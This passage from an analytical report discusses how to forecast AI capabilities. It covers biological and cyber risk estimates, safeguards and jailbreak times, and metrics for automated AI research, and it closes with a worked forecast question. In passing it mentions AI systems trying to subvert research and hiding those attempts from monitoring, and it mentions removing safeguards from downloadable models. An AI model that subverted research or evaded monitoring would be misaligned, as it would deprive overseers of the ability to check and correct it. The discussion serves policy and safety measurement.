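The early test result does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate of the danger should now be 1.5%, because they gave that figure while imagining AI in the 2030s. Someone who expected the result in 2035 may also have assumed that AI would by then be running laboratory equipment and planning long projects. The result came ten years early, and those other developments did not necessarily come with it. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models of roughly o3's generation, supports this caution, since very few novices in either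 group finished the sequence.

The experts also thought that the risk could fall back to about 0.4% if companies protected their models and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Since these precautions could almost cancel the fivefold rise in risk, there is a strong argument for forecasting the capability so that governments know when they need them.

Forecasts of the epidemic itself would take far too long to check. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 92.7% if it is 1.5%, so five years without one would do little to show which estimate was right.

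### What safeguards and defenders change

Both the cyber and the biological results depend on whether testers switch off a model's safeguards. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers use versions that refuse many such requests, so AISI's result does not directly measure what those customers can do with the models.

Safeguards have improved. The government's press release says the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. But every system tested remained vulnerable in some way, and several hours is not much for a determined attacker with the right skills.

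Another limit is that users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2025 that the best of these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, and more recent estimates put the gap at 4 to 6 months. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and March 2027. Haigh expects this to happen sometime in 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so the gap could widen again.

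The date of the downloadable model may matter more to the hospital's security chief than the date of Astra, but Astra's date is more useful to a government worried that another state might steal a model or build its own.

Defenders get better AI too. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) in 2025, compared with 37% a year earlier, and repaired 43. AISI also tried several models on its own systems, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

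Defenders may use the same model to remove the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit with it, which is a serious objection to treating an attack capability as a forecast of harm. But the two sides face different odds. In DARPA's contest, 27 flaws remained, and an attacker with an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. Repairs also help only the organisations that install them, which the NCSC now advises doing within hours. In AISI's exercise, one basic commercial alarm system failed to report any of the AI agents' activity as a security event.

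### Which of these targets the public could check

AISI's simulated networks are the best candidates for a public forecast because AISI is separate from the AI companies, publishes the number of attempts and can run the same test on several models. The forecast would have to specify the budget, the state of the safeguards, the number of successes required and the version of the network, since AISI plans to change Zero Energy to fix the setup error and to test models from both outside and inside.

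OpenAI and Anthropic announce their designations, so these are easy to check. But as with the companies' research thresholds, a forecast of them would be about a company's decision.

A novice trial could also settle a question publicly if its organisers chose the main outcome measure beforehand, recruited enough people and promised to publish the result whatever it was. They could publish the success rates while keeping the details of the tasks private. But a government might prefer to keep a strongly positive result secret while it prepared. If no result appeared, outsiders couldn't tell whether nobody had run the trial or AI had done alarmingly well.

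Checking the NCSC's ransomware forecast would require a victim to disclose the attack and an investigator to explain what AI contributed. This is plausible when an attack shuts down a power network, but much less plausible when a company quietly pays the ransom.

Mitre's decisive cyber weapon is the least suitable target for a public forecast. A state that had one would hide it, because an enemy who knew which vulnerabilities it exploited could fix them. Forecasters with security clearances might be able to determine among themselves whether such a weapon existed, but everyone else would probably find out only if someone used it.

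## One set of facts under every definition, and a specimen forecast question

By early December 2026, AI had met some of the targets in the earlier sections and missed others, and nobody could tell whether it had met several more. The table applies each definition to the same facts. A dash means that the target concerns an ability, so there is no change for AI to have caused.

| Target | Quantity and threshold | Baseline | Must AI be the cause? | Data needed | Who decides | Result |
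|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers | – | Performance and cost in all kinds of work | Nobody named | Not met: machines can't do much physical work |
| METR and FRI's threefold acceleration | Effective compute doubles three times as often for two years | Average of 2018–2024 | No | Economic value of old and new models | An imagined panel | Undecidable: no panel, no agreed baseline |
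| *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder | Matches the best coder at 30 times the speed | A company's best coder | – | Success rates, speed and cost | Nobody named | Not met: OpenAI's agents fail most two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | The same company with both | – | Effect of each loss | Nobody named | Undecidable: no company has tried either loss |
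| Cotra's full automation | Losing all technical staff slows progress by under 25% | Pace with the staff | – | Progress without staff | Nobody named | Not met: people still supply most key ideas |
| Kwa's 99% automation | AI does 99% of research work alone | All research work | – | Records of who did what | Nobody named | Not met: AI mostly assists people |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research staff | Present staff | – | Projects without staff | Anthropic | Not met: Anthropic found no fully autonomous area of work |
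| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress doubles and seems likely to speed up further | Fastest earlier period, and today's pace without AI | Plausibly | Both baseline rates | Anthropic | Undecidable: Anthropic has published neither rate |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress is "substantially" faster | Historical rate | Yes | Past and present rates | Google DeepMind | Undecidable: no figure for "substantially" |
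| OpenAI, High (research) | Helps as much as an engineer for every researcher | Researchers in 2024 | Yes | Output with and without AI | OpenAI | Met, on OpenAI's own finding |
| OpenAI, Critical (research) | Superhuman research agent, or five times the pace | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | Yes, for the pace | Tests and rates of progress | OpenAI | Not met: no sign of a fivefold pace |
| OpenAI's research intern | Completes some tasks of several days | A skilled researcher's time | – | Task records | OpenAI | Met, on OpenAI's own measurements |
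| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Carries out a novel attack, given a broad goal | Well-protected targets | – | Simulated attacks | OpenAI | Met, on OpenAI's finding, with support from AISI |
| Doubled success for novices in a laboratory | Twice as many complete the tasks | Novices with only the internet | Yes | A large randomised trial | The organisers | Undecidable: no public trial of 2026 models |

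Every research target that AI has met involves helping people who remain in charge, and AI has missed every research target that requires it to replace them. Most of the research targets that can't be judged either way depend on a comparison that nobody has made or published, such as how fast a laboratory would work without AI. The main evidence for every "met" in the table is a company's own announcement, and only the cyber result has strong outside support.

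Targets with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI has reached its "research intern" target but not the "automated AI researcher" it wants by 2028. An AI could become an "automated coder", which a company would prefer to its engineers, long before it became a "superhuman coder", which would work 30 times as fast as the best of them.

"AI progress has doubled" is also ambiguous. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which comes close to supporting the claim. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned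 to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Even a pace 1.9 times the old one isn't enough to resolve the threefold question, which covers two years. From December 2024 to December 2026, Anthropic would have had ten months at the old pace and 14 at the new one. That equals about 37 months of progress at the old pace in 24 months, an acceleration of about 1.5 times. This would be threefold relative to the 2018–2024 average only if the old pace was already twice that average.

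### Why experts read the same numbers differently

Better data might not end these disagreements. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for company researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It reported in January 2026 that the participants talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. The table applies four of these models to a pace that has doubled.

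| Model | Why the pace doubled | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and each gain helps produce the next | The pace keeps rising, perhaps to 10 and then 100 times |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but each gain contributes too little to the next | The gains shrink and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI has sped up coding and experiments but can't do the rest | The pace stops rising |
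| Expanding pie | AI has taken over old tasks, and people have moved to new ones | Progress may be very fast, but it still needs people |

If AI can speed up only half of the original work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2, so a speedup of 1.9 would mean that the acceleration was almost over. Under the explosion model, the same 1.9 would be an early point on a rising curve.

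Each side can also explain away evidence against it. When models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect a plateau can reply that these were the easiest tasks to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

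CSET proposes tracking AI's progress through increasingly advanced research skills, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting strategy. The time AI takes to master the earlier skills might suggest when it will master the last. But CSET knew of no benchmarks for the two most advanced skills, and warns that evidence about them may appear only shortly before full automation.

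The participants also disagreed about what would happen once AI could automate AI research. Some thought it would soon be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as materials science. How soon AI would become good at other fields is a separate question from the pace of research, and one forecast shouldn't cover both.

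Forecasters could make new evidence more useful by writing down their predictions for the next year before it arrives. After a doubling, for instance, a believer in the explosion model should think another doubling much more likely than a believer in Amdahl's law would.

### Fourteen measurements

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and what effect this has. The table lists the main ones.

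| Measurement | What it would reveal | Who would collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tests, for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | What AI could do, and what people still add | Companies and outside evaluators | Test answers leak into training data; companies omit weak results |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Companies, or outsiders using public models | Larger training runs can look like better methods |
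| Staff surveys | Which teams and tasks AI helps most | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Companies, with tracking software | Priorities change for other reasons |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI helps choose training runs or divide up compute | Companies, when managers approve a decision | Staff play down AI's role |
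| Errors in AI's work | How many get past human review | Companies | A company can define "error" narrowly |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How closely people need to watch it | Companies, from monitoring | AI hides its attempts |
| Division of compute | How much goes to AI working inside the company | Companies, or outsiders from spending data | Companies use different categories |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Companies, from their accounts | Chip prices change |

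The remaining measurements cover headcount, the actions a company lets AI take without approval, tests for misaligned behaviour, and experiments on whether a company would catch an AI told to sabotage its research.

A company can most easily influence a result when it defines the categories and benefits from the answer. It could report a high level of automation to impress investors, or a low one to avoid government intervention. Accounting figures are harder to manipulate but can still be misleading. If a laboratory spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, compute is 80% of its research budget. A 50% rise in chip prices would raise that share to 86%, even though AI was doing no more of the research.

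Headcount alone is also a poor guide to how close a company is to full automation. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, so the company could keep hiring until shortly before it gets there.

Measuring better methods is difficult too, because some improvements are worth more in large training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small run and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times as much compute. Researchers therefore have to state how large a run they used to measure a gain. Otherwise, a laboratory that had only built bigger models could seem to have invented better methods.

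Chan and colleagues recommend combining the measurements. For example, AI taking part in more major decisions while making errors more often would be more worrying than either change alone. The programme's main advantage over the targets in the first table is that it covers whether people can still check the research, which none of them does. However, most of the measurements detect automation only after it has happened. Also, if a laboratory had automated everything except one task that was holding it back, automating that task could greatly increase the pace of research but would hardly change the measurements.

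### What companies have to report

Existing law requires companies to publish little of this. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It also protects some whistleblowers. In January, CSET concluded that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did little to make indicators of automated research public. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but CSET points out that it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

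CSET's proposals include detailed confidential reports to government and more general reports to the public. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments start with AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, and the two compute measurements, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could require reports under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. OpenAI has also asked for a legal duty to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement.

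Some participants with government experience warned that strict disclosure duties could backfire. Companies have shared information with officials informally, but might let their lawyers decide what to share once the law set a minimum. A law could also require measurements that were soon out of date. These are good reasons to let a regulator revise the list of required measurements, but voluntary disclosure has the more serious weakness that a company can stop when the numbers become embarrassing.

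### A complete question

A forecaster can't count on the law to supply the evidence, so a usable question has to specify where it will come from. For example:

> During 2027, will the highest ECI score of any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including unreleased models, rise by at least 30 points, and will an outside evaluator attribute to AI at least half of the increase in pace over 15 points a year?

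These rules would go with it:

- The evaluator uses the version of the ECI in force on 1 January 2027. At least five of its benchmarks must still have a best score below 90% at the end of the year.
- A model counts from the day its training finished.
- At least 10 of the points must come in each half of the year.
- AI's share of the increase is (observed pace − pace without AI) / (observed pace − 15). "Without AI" means with the same staff and chips, but only the AI systems available at the end of 2024.
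- METR decides by 31 March 2028, or AISI if METR can't. The evaluator's central estimates settle the answer.
- If one of the three companies refuses access, the question is void.

Using the ECI avoids the need for the imagined panel in METR and FRI's question, and outsiders can check the scores of public models. The baseline of 15 points a year is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. Anthropic's fit to eight of its own models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, gave 13.6 on its version of the index. The question fixes the baseline because METR's results varied so much with the method of analysis. Without a fixed baseline, people could argue about the old pace after seeing the new one.

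Using the best model from any of three companies prevents one company from meeting the target just by catching up with its rivals. It also makes the question harder than one about Anthropic alone, as METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests. Unreleased models count because leaving them out could hide an acceleration. Dating every model from the end of its training treats released and unreleased models alike.

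The half-year rule excludes a single jump, and the rule about cause excludes a year in which companies just bought more chips. "At least half" is a fairly low bar, since METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Evaluators can't measure precisely enough to apply a stricter requirement.

An outside evaluation takes a lot of staff time, but not a prohibitive amount. Bot Mutiny puts METR's work at Anthropic at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, so studying three companies at once might take seven or eight people.

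### Two invented results

Both data sets below are invented. Ranges for the gain are 95% intervals, and the range for the pace without AI is what the evaluator considers plausible.

| | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on 1 January 2027 | 172 | 172 |
| Best score on 1 July | 190 | 185 |
| Best score on 31 December | 210 | 203 |
| Gain over the year | 38 (33 to 43) | 31 (26 to 36) |
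| Estimated gain without AI | 20 (17 to 24) | 24 (18 to 28) |
| AI's share of the increase in pace | 78% | 44% |
| Answer | Yes | No |

In the clear case, AI's share is (38 − 20) / (38 − 15), or 78%. Even if the companies could have gained 24 points without newer AI, AI's share would be 61%, so the answer would not change.

In the borderline case, the pace has more than doubled, but the evaluator thinks extra chips and staff would have produced much of the increase anyway. AI's share is (31 − 24) / (31 − 15), or 44%, so the question resolves as No. If the evaluator had estimated a gain of 23 without AI instead of 24, the share would have been exactly half and the question would have resolved as Yes. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. There is also only about a 65% chance that the true gain is 30 or more.

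The evaluator should therefore publish separate answers on pace and cause. Someone who saw only the No might conclude that progress hadn't doubled, when by the estimate it had.

### What could go wrong

Epoch AI may revise the index during the year by adding benchmarks or correcting old ones. If a revision reduced the borderline gain from 31 to 29, the answer on pace would depend on which version the evaluator used. Specifying the version in advance prevents this, but keeps any mistakes in that version. The evaluator could also report the revised figure without letting it change the answer.

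The fixed version becomes less useful as its benchmarks saturate. In the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, suppose a question has difficulty 150 and the sharpness *a* is 0.1. A model's chance of answering correctly rises from 50% to 73% as its ability goes from 150 to 160, but only from 95% to 98% as it goes from 180 to 190. On a test of 100 such questions, going from 180 to 190 would add about three correct answers, a gain that a few faulty questions could hide. If fewer than five benchmarks remain hard enough, the evaluator should declare the forecast question void.

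Redacted evidence makes the judgement harder to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But the question needs only estimates of the pace and of AI's share, and Anthropic let METR publish both kinds of figure in November. A company should agree before the year begins not to redact these estimates. If a company refuses access, voiding the question is better than answering No, because a No would make secrecy look like slow progress.

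Developers may also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). If the leading companies gain 24 points in nine months and then pause for three, the answer is No, even though they were progressing at 32 points a year before the pause. The question should still count the whole year, because a pause delays the next model. The evaluator can also publish the pace outside the pause, and forecasters can give a second probability that assumes no pause.

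The answer might also come too late. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but its review didn't come out until November. Under the rules above, progress could double in early 2027 without an official answer until March 2028. A government that needs 18 months to pass a law should ask for quarterly estimates. It should also ask about a higher threshold, since Anthropic may be close to 30 points a year. If METR's factor of 1.9 applies to the earlier slope of 13.6, Anthropic is already gaining about 26 points a year on its own index.

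### Two, three and ten times the old pace

Asking about several thresholds helps with late answers and shows differences between forecasters that a single threshold would hide. Here are two invented forecasters' probabilities for the pace, whatever its cause.

| Pace in 2027 | Gain required | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 30 points | 50% | 50% |
| Three times | 45 points | 40% | 10% |
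| Ten times | 150 points | 20% | 0.5% |

A and B agree on the doubling question, but A thinks a doubling would probably lead to much more acceleration, as in CSET's explosion model, while B expects the pace to level off. So they should give a government very different advice.

The extra thresholds also make it possible to score the two forecasters. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. In the clear case, the gain of 38 points passes the first threshold and misses the others. A's average score is 0.15 and B's is 0.09, whereas both would have scored 0.25 on the doubling question alone. One year is too little to show who is the better forecaster, but the scores would begin to separate them.

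A single threshold at 30 points would give a gain of 29 points the same answer as no gain, whereas with three thresholds, a small error near 30 points affects only one of the answers. The thresholds also suit different decisions. A doubling of the pace might justify requiring outside evaluators, while a government might reserve emergency powers for a tripling.

The tenfold threshold needs a different measure. It means a gain of 150 points in one year, as much as ten years of ordinary progress, and the benchmarks in use at the start would almost certainly saturate long before the end. The evaluator would have to either add harder tests during the year and link them to the old ones using models scored on both, or estimate the growth of effective compute.
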